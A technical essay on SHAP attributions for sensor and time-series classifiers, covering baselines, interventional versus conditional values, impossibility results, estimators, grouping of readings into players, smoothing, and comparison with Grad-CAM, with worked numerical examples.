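With a background sample, SHAP explains why the output is above or below the average output for the windows in that sample. Tempel and colleagues used 100 random training samples of body movement as the background. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the average output as easier to interpret than the output for one arbitrary input. However, the average may not match the output for any actual window. If half the background windows have a walking probability of 0 and half have 1, SHAP explains the difference from 0.5. The explanation also depends on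 which activities the background contains. If it contains only sitting, SHAP shows what separates this walk from sitting, rather than from another activity such as climbing stairs.

With a single baseline, a reading that equals its baseline value always receives zero, however the network uses it. A fall detector might rely on the stillness after a jolt, but with a baseline of zeros the still gyroscope readings would get no credit. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls this problem zero-baseline insensitivity. It rejects one remedy, the baseline at maximum distance, partly because it does not let the user set the reference output.

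Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. A rejected loan applicant cannot become younger, so a baseline with the applicant's own age keeps age out of the explanation. This flexibility can also hide a fault in a sensor model. In the earlier loose-strap example, a baseline from the same loosely worn device would have the same constant offset, so the offset would receive attributions close to zero.

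### Interventional and conditional values

A program that uses background data must also decide whether the replacements should fit the readings that remain. Let $x_S$ be the readings in the coalition, and $X_{\bar S}$ the random replacements for the rest. The two usual payoffs are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

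Interventional Shapley values use replacement readings drawn without regard to $x_S$, the readings that are kept, so the first half of a vigorous arm swing may be followed by readings from someone asleep. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational values, use only replacements that could plausibly accompany $x_S$.

To see the difference, suppose the model reads only channel 1, so $f = x_1$, and channel 2 is an exact copy of channel 1. Both channels equal 2 in this window and have a mean of 0.

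| Channels present | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The payoffs differ only when channel 2 is present alone. The interventional calculation then fills channel 1 with values that average 0, while the conditional calculation fills it with 2 because the two channels are always equal. Averaging over the two orders in which the channels can be added gives interventional values of (2, 0) and conditional values of (1, 1). Both pairs add up to the output of 2, and both satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own payoff function.

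Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional payoff, but to make the calculation practical they assume independent inputs, which turns the conditional payoff into the interventional one. Later papers add to the confusion. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "random" for replacements drawn without regard to the other inputs, and keeps "interventional" for those that follow the causal structure of the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy and cites Sundararajan and Najmi for the observational approach, although they criticise it. Anyone comparing studies should therefore check how the program chose replacement values and not rely on the name.

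### The dispute over which is right

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional definition in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that $v(S)$ should approximate the prediction when only the readings in $S$ are known, and that the conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations when inputs are correlated, even for a linear model, so they extended Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, to handle dependent inputs.

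Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the opposing argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number a program receives. Two channels may always agree in the world, but an engineer can still change one number in the program's input and leave the other alone. The output depends only on those numbers, so the right payoff is the average output after someone sets the inputs in $S$ and lets the others vary as usual. By this standard, a credit of 1 for channel 2 is a mistake, because changing channel 2 does not affect the output. The dummy axiom does not prevent the mistake, since it applies to $v$ and not to the model, and channel 2 does add to the payoff in the conditional game.

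Janzing and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on a public dataset of smartphone activity recordings, with 561 computed features and 10,299 samples. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and interventional values came closer to it. However, that product is the exact interventional value for a linear model, so the test shows only how far conditional values depart from the interventional definition. A supporter of the conditional definition would not accept that product as the true contribution.

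Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. In their first case, a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the mean, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. This is expected, because the test itself intervenes on the model's inputs, but an applicant who wants a different decision also needs to know which changes to those inputs lower the predicted risk.

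In Chen and colleagues' second case, the aim is to discover something about the world. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. With a less sparse model, interventional values also spread credit across correlated genes, so changing how the model is trained can be part of the remedy.

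By this reasoning, an engineer debugging an activity classifier should use interventional values, and a physiologist who wants to know which channels carry information about a disease has reason to prefer conditional ones. Chen and colleagues consider the first purpose more common. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that preferring interventional values detaches the model from the setting where people use it and makes its effects on real populations harder to assess. Conditional values can, for example, reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive attribute that its designers deliberately left out.

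Both definitions have problems on real data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between them a catch-22. Interventional values require running the network on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data. With the two copied channels, a network could learn $f = 6x_1 - 5x_2$ instead of $f = x_1$. The two functions agree on every real window because the channels are always equal. At (2, 2), the interventional values of the new function are (12, −10). These values describe its arithmetic correctly, but the large opposing numbers reflect inputs that never occur. The paper also cites Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on Kernel SHAP's artificial inputs, so that the explanations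 looked fair.

Conditional values remain (1, 1) for both functions, but they depend on which redundant channels the user includes. In the product model with independent readings of mean zero, each reading has a value of 3 at (2, 3). Adding a copy of $x_2$ as a third player raises the first reading's value to 4 and gives $x_2$ and its copy 1 each, although the model and its prediction stay the same. This matters for an ECG because it has redundant leads.

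Conditional values also require an estimate of how the absent readings depend on those in every possible coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi show that estimating this from training examples with exactly the same values can give all readings equal shares, whatever the model does. If no other example shares any reading exactly with the input, every coalition except the empty one matches only the input itself. The first reading in each order then receives the whole difference, so each reading in a window of 768 would get 1/768 of it. Treating similar values as matches avoids this result, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

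### What the axioms do not guarantee

Some objections apply to both kinds of value. Kumar and colleagues point out that when a model multiplies independent readings with mean zero, the readings get equal shares whatever their sizes. The product model gives 3 and 3 at (2, 3), and also at (0.1, 60). An equal split is defensible, because the output falls to zero if either reading is removed, but it is a poor guide to the effect of changing a reading. At (2, 3), raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 3 to the output, while raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 2. Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the linearity axiom, which suits models that are sums but has little justification for others. If a network recognises a gesture only when a jolt and a twist coincide, the Shapley values divide the credit between the two but don't show that they had to coincide.

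Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on feature attribution in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats the parts of a sum separately, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user generally cannot use these attributions to predict, better than by random guessing, how the output responds when a reading changes near its current value.

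A reading's Shapley value does not show whether the prediction would rise or fall if the reading increased slightly. Suppose a model takes a single reading, with a baseline of 0 and an observed value of 1, and compare $f = x$ with $g = 3x - 2x^2$. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reading, so the Shapley value is 1 in both cases. But when the reading rises slightly above 1, $f$ increases and $g$ decreases. The Shapley value here depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints, and a flexible network can produce almost any outputs between and around them.

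This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads on every trained network, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average across eight standard datasets. SHAP values still add up exactly to the difference from the reference, as the efficiency axiom requires. But a user cannot infer from the values alone that raising a reading with a positive value will raise the output, or that the network ignores a reading with a value of zero. An engineer who suspects the loose-strap fault therefore cannot use a near-zero SHAP value for the offset to dismiss it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly by changing the reading many times and recording the output.

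Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an input with a Shapley value of zero can still be relevant to the prediction. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose fixed values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions in which relevant inputs have a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant inputs have nonzero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of any number of yes-or-no variables, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one.

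*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of misleading Shapley values. Two inputs can each be 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$. At (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, yet the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 0.25. Because the inputs are independent, interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same here, so switching between them does not help.

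The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero because its two contributions cancel. The average output is 0.75. If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If it joins after $x_2$, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The zero correctly describes how $x_1$ moved the prediction from the average, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x_1$ did not settle the prediction. Users who read SHAP values as a list of what mattered usually want to know something closer to whether an input settled the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues report similar examples for continuous and differentiable models, so the effect is not limited to yes-or-no inputs.

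### Replies and corrected definitions

Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two definitions is not a flaw if each has its proper use. This partly answers the catch-22, but not the objection about products. Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence, from researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in published discoveries, and more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Citation counts measure how widely the method is used, not whether its users interpret the values correctly. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) instead advises against using the existing definition at all, on the grounds that nobody knows in advance when it will mislead.

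The main proposed fix keeps Shapley's formula but changes the payoff. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduced several alternative payoffs. In the version Létoffé and colleagues use, $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the inputs in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In their example, the corrected scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In general, an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. However, the scores no longer show whether an input raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

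Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with ordinary SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. They measured agreement between the two methods' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.05 to 0.08 on the tabular dataset where it was lowest, and 0 on the digits. These results vary more than their conclusion of "essentially no correlation" suggests. The experiment measures only how much the scores disagree, so it cannot show which are more useful.

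For a complex model, their program cannot check every possible input, so it checks the guarantee against a sample. Continuous sensor readings then cause the same problem as they do for conditional values. If no other window in the sample has exactly the same value for a reading, fixing that reading leaves only the original window, and the guarantee holds trivially. If this happens for all 768 readings, they all receive equal scores. The readings would need to be rounded or grouped into larger players before the corrected scores could be very informative about a raw window.

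When inputs are correlated, training can choose arbitrarily which ones the network uses. With two copied channels, one training run can produce a network that uses only channel 1, and the next a network that uses only channel 2. The two networks make identical predictions, but their interventional values are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Conditional values don't solve this problem when the inputs have equal causal effects. For the two copied channels, they produce a tie, which leaves the channels unordered.

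Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their absolute SHAP values, which reduced reversals in the ranking to below 1%. For the copied channels, the average approaches (1, 1). The average describes what networks trained on these data tend to use, but an engineer who needs to know why one installed network raised an alarm still needs that network's own values.

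## How SHAP is estimated on long signals

An exact Shapley calculation needs the payoff of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. The wrist device's six channels form 64 coalitions, so with 100 background windows the network has to run about 6,400 times, which is easy. A week of hourly data on 65 variables has 168 × 65 = 10,920 readings. If each reading is a player, the number of coalitions, $2^{10{,}920}$, has 3,288 digits. For windows of this size, programs either estimate the Shapley values of single readings or combine the readings into fewer players.

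### Sampling orders and coalitions

Permutation sampling follows Shapley's definition directly. The program draws a random order of the readings, starts from a background window, and inserts the real readings one at a time in that order. After each insertion, it runs the network and credits the change in output to that reading. It repeats this with new orders and averages the results.

Suppose a gesture detector computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, where $x_1$ is a jolt of 3, $x_2$ is a twist of 1, and the baseline is zero for both. The output is 1, but either reading alone gives 0, so whichever reading is added second receives all the credit. A single order gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the average over random orders approaches the Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5). The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.025 after 400. For a window of 768 readings and a single baseline, 100 orders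 require 76,900 runs of the network.

The contributions in every order add up to the full difference from the baseline, so even a very noisy estimate has the right total. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate. Some programs instead draw a separate sample for each reading, as in the version Lundberg and Lee describe, so their totals can also be slightly wrong.

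Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together by regression. It runs the network on a sample of coalitions and fits the formula $v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$ to the outputs, giving each coalition the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For six channels, the weight is 1/6 for a coalition of one or five channels, 1/24 for two or four, and 1/36 for three. A coalition of one shows what a channel does by itself, and a coalition of five shows what the missing channel would add. In a coalition of three, the effects of several channels are harder to separate. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the program forces the fit to match their payoffs exactly.

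Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition. In their 2017 tests, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than permutation sampling to reach a similar accuracy, but the models were decision trees with 10 or 100 inputs. A regression with 10,920 unknown values needs roughly that many coalitions to have a unique solution, unless the program adds further constraints. In *ShaTS* (2025), Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó used the SHAP software library's automatic setting, which draws 2,048 coalitions plus two for every input. For the week of hourly data, that makes 23,888 coalitions. With 100 background windows, the network would run about 2.4 million times to explain one prediction.

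### Estimates by backpropagation

GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP avoid most of this computation by working backwards through the network, which gives values for all the readings at once. Unlike permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP, they need access to the network's internal calculations.

GradientSHAP draws a background window and picks a random point on the straight line between it and the real window. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to every reading at that point, multiplies each gradient by the difference between the reading and its background value, and averages the results over many draws. In the gesture detector, the line runs from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and the sum of the readings exceeds 3 only in the last quarter. A point in that quarter gives (3, 1) and any other point gives (0, 0), so the average approaches (0.75, 0.25). These averaged values add up to the output of 1,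 although the values from any single draw add up to 4 or 0.

More draws reduce the noise in GradientSHAP's estimate, but it converges on integrated gradients averaged over the background windows, not on the Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5). The detector needs both readings to produce any output, so Shapley's rule splits the credit equally, while GradientSHAP splits it in proportion to each reading's distance from the baseline.

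DeepSHAP adapts an earlier method called DeepLIFT. It runs the real window and a background window through the network and, at each unit, divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier. It then combines the multipliers backwards through the layers by the chain rule, as backpropagation does with gradients. In the detector, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −3 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/4 and the values are again 0.75 and 0.25. The two methods agree for a single unit like this one, but they can differ in deeper networks.

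Lundberg and Lee describe DeepSHAP as an approximation that computes SHAP values for each simple component of the network and then combines them as if the whole network were linear. With this approximation, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of background windows and the size of the network. In *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, Basu (2025) applied DeepSHAP to a one-dimensional convolutional network for smartphone activity data. Each input had 64 rows of 563 features, or about 36,000 numbers.

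These two estimators blur the common distinction between gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM and methods based on Shapley values. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, for example, lists GradientSHAP with Grad-CAM as a gradient-based method but puts SHAP itself among the methods that alter the input. A study that reports only "SHAP values" doesn't identify the estimator it used, which matters because Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP can rank the same readings differently.

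### Segments, channels and windows as players

Programs can also reduce the number of players by grouping readings. If each player is a segment of time covering all the channels, ten segments form 1,024 coalitions, and a program can evaluate them all. Cutting each of six channels into ten segments gives 60 players and about $10^{18}$ coalitions, so the program has to sample again. Grouping also makes the artificial inputs less strange, because it joins the two recordings at only a few points instead of mixing them at random from one step to the next.

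A group's SHAP value can differ from the sum of its members' values. In the earlier model $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with every reading equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, each reading gets 1/3 when the readings are the players. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from the accelerometer and $x_3$ from the gyroscope, the accelerometer's total is 2/3. When the two sensors are the players instead, each gets 1/2. Summing the values of individual readings therefore favours the sensor that supplies more of the readings in a joint pattern. The two procedures agree if readings affect the output only alone or in pairs, but a network that recognises a waveform usually combines many readings.

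Franco de la Peña and colleagues compared the two procedures on a recurrent network that detects cyberattacks on a small water-treatment plant built for research. Each window covers ten seconds and contains 690 inputs from 44 sensors and actuators. Their method, ShaTS, groups the inputs before it calculates any values. The groups can be the ten time steps, the 44 devices or the six stages of the plant. They also ran Kernel SHAP on the single inputs and summed the results. Across 21 detected attacks, ShaTS ranked the attacked device first in 14 and Kernel SHAP in 6. ShaTS ranked the affected stage first in 19 and Kernel SHAP in 8.

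Grouping may not explain the whole gap. ShaTS drew up to 880 coalitions for each of the 44 devices, while Kernel SHAP drew 3,428 for all 690 inputs together, so Kernel SHAP's values were probably noisier. The attacked device is also an imperfect standard for judging the explanations, because tampering with a valve changes readings further along the plant, and the network may have detected the attack from those.

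*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts Kernel SHAP to recurrent networks and applies it to a model that detects bank fraud from a customer's sequence of logins and payments. The players can be whole channels, whole time steps or single cells, meaning one channel at one step. Because sequences can be long, TimeSHAP merges the oldest steps into one player. To choose which steps to merge, it splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and calculates the SHAP value of each exactly, which takes only four coalitions. It then moves the boundary back in time until the value of the older part falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.025, the median sequence length fell from 138.5 steps to 14.

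To score single cells (one channel at one time step), TimeSHAP first finds the important channels and time steps. It treats each cell where an important channel and an important step cross as a separate player, and merges the rest into larger groups. For example, if two of 60 steps and three of 10 channels are important, this leaves 13 players instead of 600.

Merging the oldest steps suits fraud detection better than many sensor tasks, because a fall or an irregular heartbeat can occur anywhere in the input. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues make this objection in *WindowSHAP* and group neighbouring steps throughout the input. Their simplest version cuts every channel into windows of equal length. On hospital records with 62 variables over 120 hours, ten-hour windows reduce 7,440 readings to 744 players. A second version, Dynamic WindowSHAP, starts with each channel as one player and halves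 any window whose SHAP value exceeds a threshold, so it adds detail only where those values are large.

Nayebi and colleagues tested WindowSHAP on three recurrent networks trained on clinical data. They altered the readings that each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's error rose. In most comparisons, WindowSHAP did as well as or better than Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that when SHAP values of opposite sign at neighbouring steps cancel within a window, the window is unimportant. This is reasonable if those values are noise. But if the first half of a channel raises the output by 0.3 and the second half lowers it by 0.3, the channel's total is zero, so Dynamic WindowSHAP never splits it. TimeSHAP can also miss evidence in the older part of a sequence when opposite effects cancel.

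A third version of WindowSHAP slides a window along the signal. At each position, the part of a channel inside the window is one player and the part outside is another, and each reading receives the average from all the windows that contain it. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, use a similar procedure for signals with one channel. If $x_w$ is the input with only window $w$ present and $x_{\bar w}$ is the input with only the rest present, the value of the window is

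$$\phi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\bar w}) + f(x_w) - f(\bar x)\big]$$

where $\bar x$ is the background. This is an exact Shapley value, but only for a game between the window and everything else. In the model $x_1x_2x_3$, if each reading is its own window, each gets 1/2, and the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

Averaging overlapping windows also spreads credit to readings just outside an event. On synthetic signals with known attributions, only 49% of the readings that TSHAP marked as relevant were relevant in the right direction. Le Nguyen and Ifrim therefore offer a version that merges neighbouring relevant windows into one player and recalculates its value. This raised the figure to 95%, but the method found only 78% of the relevant readings, down from 98%.

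### Where to cut the signal

A program can place segment boundaries at regular intervals or where the signal changes. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared equal-length segments with those found by seven change-point algorithms in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. They used permutation-based sampling to estimate SHAP values for four classifiers, one of them a convolutional network. The five datasets ranged from one channel of 150 time steps to one channel of 4,767, and included three-axis accelerometer recordings of hand gestures and eight channels of body positions during a weightlifting exercise. They ran the calculations with two backgrounds, all zeros and the average training window, and scored the results with two families of perturbation tests.

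For most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation nor the background made much difference to the scores. Segments of equal length did as well as or better than most segmentation algorithms, and took no extra computation. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than how the program chooses their boundaries, although their results mainly compare algorithms and backgrounds.

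The clearest exception was the convolutional network on the longest recordings, which show the brightness of stars. Three algorithms divided these recordings into segments of very uneven length. Their explanations scored worse than the others when the test replaced important readings with random noise and the background was zeros, but better when the test used the overall mean. The scores therefore depend as much on the test as on the segments.

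Uneven segments also cause a problem when a program converts segment values into a score for each reading. Suppose a segment of 60 readings has a value of 6 and a segment of 5 readings has a value of 3. If every reading gets its segment's value, the long segment ranks first. Dividing by length instead gives 0.1 and 0.6 per reading, which reverses the order and makes the scores in each segment add up to its value. WindowSHAP already used this rule, and Papadeas and colleagues found that it improved the scores in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest where segment lengths varied most. There was practically no gain with equal segments, since dividing every value by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

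When a signal has several channels, SHAP can be applied to all of them joined end to end or to each one separately. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) compared the two approaches. On one dataset, the joined version scored 1.00 for explanation quality and the channel-by-channel version scored 0.05. However, random attributions scored 0.99 on the same test, so the result is not good evidence for either approach.

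### Background data and noise between runs

Papadeas and colleagues found that backgrounds of zeros and of the average window usually scored about the same. When one scored clearly better, it was more often the average, though the ranking sometimes differed between their two families of tests. In preliminary runs, a background of several random training windows did marginally better than either but took much more computation.

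Le Nguyen and Ifrim found much larger differences on synthetic signals. Each signal contained two bursts of a sine wave, and a hand-written classifier gave a positive result if the two frequencies added up to more than 60. The table compares TSHAP's output with the attributions the researchers assigned to the classifier. A similarity of 1 means the two have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

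| Background | Average probability of the background's predicted class | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Average of the training signals | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Average of the two class averages | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| All 30 training signals | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| A signal at the decision threshold | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The assigned attributions measure each burst against half the threshold, so they already assume a comparison with a borderline signal. With a background of zeros, SHAP explains the difference from silence instead, and this mismatch partly accounts for the background's poor score. The researchers also warn that zeros are not neutral, and a separate test supports this. They trained classifiers on 49 public datasets and gave each classifier a signal of zeros. 42 of the classifiers assigned it to a class with a probability above 0.95.

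A random background also adds random error. If half the available windows have a walking probability of 0 and half have 1, the average output of ten random windows has a standard deviation of 0.16 around the true mean of 0.5. With 100 windows, it falls to 0.05. DeepSHAP uses no random coalitions, but its values still change when the program draws a new background. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) reports that small random backgrounds made the individual values and the ranking of the inputs fluctuate. It also notes that the SHAP library's documentation recommends 100 samples, while published studies have used various sizes.

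The mix of classes in the background matters as well as its size. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the classes, but the ShaTS background of 500 windows kept the original proportion of attacks, 12.1%. For an accurate detector, the reference output would be near 0.12 with that background and near 0.5 with a balanced one. The SHAP values for a window with an output of 0.4 would then have a positive sum with the ShaTS background and a negative sum with the balanced one.

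Sampling coalitions at random adds noise even when the background stays fixed. Bento and colleagues ran TimeSHAP ten times on the same sequences with up to 32,000 coalitions per run. The median sequence had about $2^{139}$ possible coalitions before merging, so the sample covered almost none of them. Without merging, the standard deviation of the values was 1.71 times their mean. It fell to 0.98 times the mean with the threshold of 0.025, and to 0.68 with a threshold of 0.05. This ratio exaggerates the noise for steps whose mean value is close to zero, and merging removes many of those, so part of the improvement may come from leaving unimportant steps out of the calculation.

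Fixing the random seed makes a sampling method's output repeatable but no more accurate. Running the method several times with different seeds shows whether the highest-ranked segments keep their order.

### Smoothing the values over time

Even when sampling noise is small, SHAP values for single readings can jump from one step to the next, which makes them hard to read. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, treat the values themselves as a signal and filter them. Their method, T-SHAP, replaces each value with the average over $w$ steps on either side:

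$$s_c(t) = \frac{\phi_c(t-w) + \dots + \phi_c(t) + \dots + \phi_c(t+w)}{2w+1}$$

Here $\phi_c(t)$ is the SHAP value of channel $c$ at step $t$, and $s_c(t)$ is the smoothed value. Near the ends of the recording, where some neighbours are missing, the method averages only the values that exist. It was applied to a recurrent network that detects falls from the positions of 25 body joints.

Suppose a channel has the values (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) and $w$ is 1. The smoothed values are (0, 2, 2, 2, 0). If the network ignores the second and fourth readings, Shapley's dummy axiom requires both to receive zero, but smoothing gives each 2. Smoothing can also break the symmetry axiom. In the series (0, 6, 0, 0, 6, 6, 0), the second and fifth readings have equal values and might be interchangeable to the network, but smoothing gives them 2 and 4 because their neighbours differ.

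Smoothing preserves the total in the first example, but not always. If the 6 comes at the start, the shorter average at the edge turns (6, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 2, 0, 0, 0), which adds up to 5. Saleh and Tabatabaei also describe an alternative that mixes each value with the previous smoothed value. With equal weights, it turns (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 3, 1.5, 0.75), so some credit moves to time steps after the event and some is lost at the end of the window. Both filters are linear, so Shapley's linearity axiom always holds after smoothing, but smoothing can violate the other three.

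Saleh and Tabatabaei state in their abstract that smoothing preserves the theoretical properties of Shapley-based attributions. Their description of the method is more accurate in saying that T-SHAP does not redefine contributions in the game-theoretic sense. They acknowledge that a large $w$ can blur short events. Smoothing reduces random error, but it treats real changes the same way. If a jolt raises the score by 4 and the rebound one step later lowers it by 4, averaging over a short window can reduce both contributions to almost zero.

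Other ways of averaging or summing SHAP values cause similar losses. *Prediction of Technical State of Mechanical Systems*, a study of engine sensors, reports that SHAP values averaged over time windows no longer added up to the predicted probability of failure. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)* applied a gradient-based SHAP estimator to brain recordings and summed the absolute values over all the electrodes to find the most important moments, so the totals don't show whether a moment raised or lowered the output.

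Grouping the readings before the calculation avoids these problems at the group level. If an engineer treats each tenth of a second as one player, each of these segments gets its own Shapley value, and the values add up to the difference between the network's output for the signal and its output for the reference. Dividing a segment's value evenly among its readings again gives credit to readings that may not have affected the output, so the values are best shown as one block per segment rather than as a smooth curve.

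## Why the two methods give different answers for the same prediction

SHAP values can differ from a Grad-CAM map of the same prediction even when they are calculated exactly, with no sampling noise. A window with four time steps and two channels shows why.

### One window, several answers

Suppose the accelerometer reads (0, 0, 3, 0), a single jolt, and the gyroscope reads (2, 2, 2, 2), a steady rotation. The network has one filter per channel. Both filters are one time step wide and have a weight of 1, so the two feature maps equal the two signals. The class score is the sum of all the activations, 3 + 8 = 11.

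The gradient for every activation is 1, so Grad-CAM adds the two maps and gives (2, 2, 5, 2). The score is a plain sum, so SHAP with a baseline of zeros gives each reading a value equal to the reading. Adding these values over the channels also gives (2, 2, 5, 2).

Now suppose the device normally rotates at this rate, so the usual window has an accelerometer reading of 0 and a gyroscope reading of 2 throughout. The network's score for that window is 8. With the usual window as the baseline, the difference in scores is only 3, and SHAP attributes all of it to the jolt.

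If the network instead weights the gyroscope map by −0.5, the score is 3 − 4 = −1. The weighted sum of the maps is (−1, −1, 2, −1), and Grad-CAM keeps only the 2. The table shows the results for both networks.

| Gyroscope weight | Score | Grad-CAM | SHAP, baseline of zeros | SHAP, usual window as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | (2, 2, 5, 2) | jolt 3, each gyroscope reading 2 | jolt 3, all else 0 |
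| −0.5 | −1 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | jolt 3, each gyroscope reading −1 | jolt 3, all else 0 |

The last column is the same for both networks, although one counts rotation in favour of the class and the other counts it against.

### The reference point

Grad-CAM has no baseline setting, but its implicit reference is an activation of zero. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, makes this explicit by treating each position in the feature maps as a player and removing it by setting its activations to zero. If the score changed linearly as activations were removed, each position's Shapley value would be the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its gradient. This is the HiResCAM formula, and Grad-CAM agrees with it at the layer just before global average pooling.

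In the example, zero readings produce zero activations, so Grad-CAM and SHAP with a baseline of zeros share a reference. Constants inside the network can make their references differ. Suppose the gyroscope filter adds 1 to every reading and the output layer subtracts 4 to compensate. The score stays the same for any window without negative gyroscope readings, and SHAP with a baseline of zeros still gives (2, 2, 5, 2), but Grad-CAM now gives (3, 3, 6, 3). Exact Shapley values depend only on the network's inputs and outputs, whereas Grad-CAM also depends on how the network computes those outputs.

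Changing the baseline can even reverse signs. If the gyroscope usually reads 3, SHAP gives −1 to each gyroscope reading in the original network, because there is less rotation than usual. The jolt then gets 3 and the four gyroscope readings get −1 each, the same values that the network with the negative weight produces with a baseline of zeros. Without knowing the baseline, a reader cannot tell whether rotation counts against the class or is just lower than normal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite similar reversals for integrated gradients, where switching from a baseline of zeros to the mean can flip the sign of most inputs' attributions. They consider this dependence on the baseline correct, and a fault only when researchers present the result as the only possible one or do not report the baseline.

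An engineer can give Grad-CAM an explicit reference by subtracting the map of the usual window from the map of the window being explained. For the original network, this gives (2, 2, 5, 2) − (2, 2, 2, 2) = (0, 0, 3, 0), the same values SHAP gives with the usual window as its baseline. The two match exactly here because the score is a weighted sum of the activations.

### The output being explained

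The two methods also give different results if one explains the raw score and the other the probability, because a map for the probability leaves out evidence that all the classes share. Suppose the only other class has a score equal to the gyroscope total, 8, so its map is (2, 2, 2, 2). Grad-CAM applied to the probability of the jolt class gives a map proportional to the difference between the two classes' maps, (0, 0, 3, 0).

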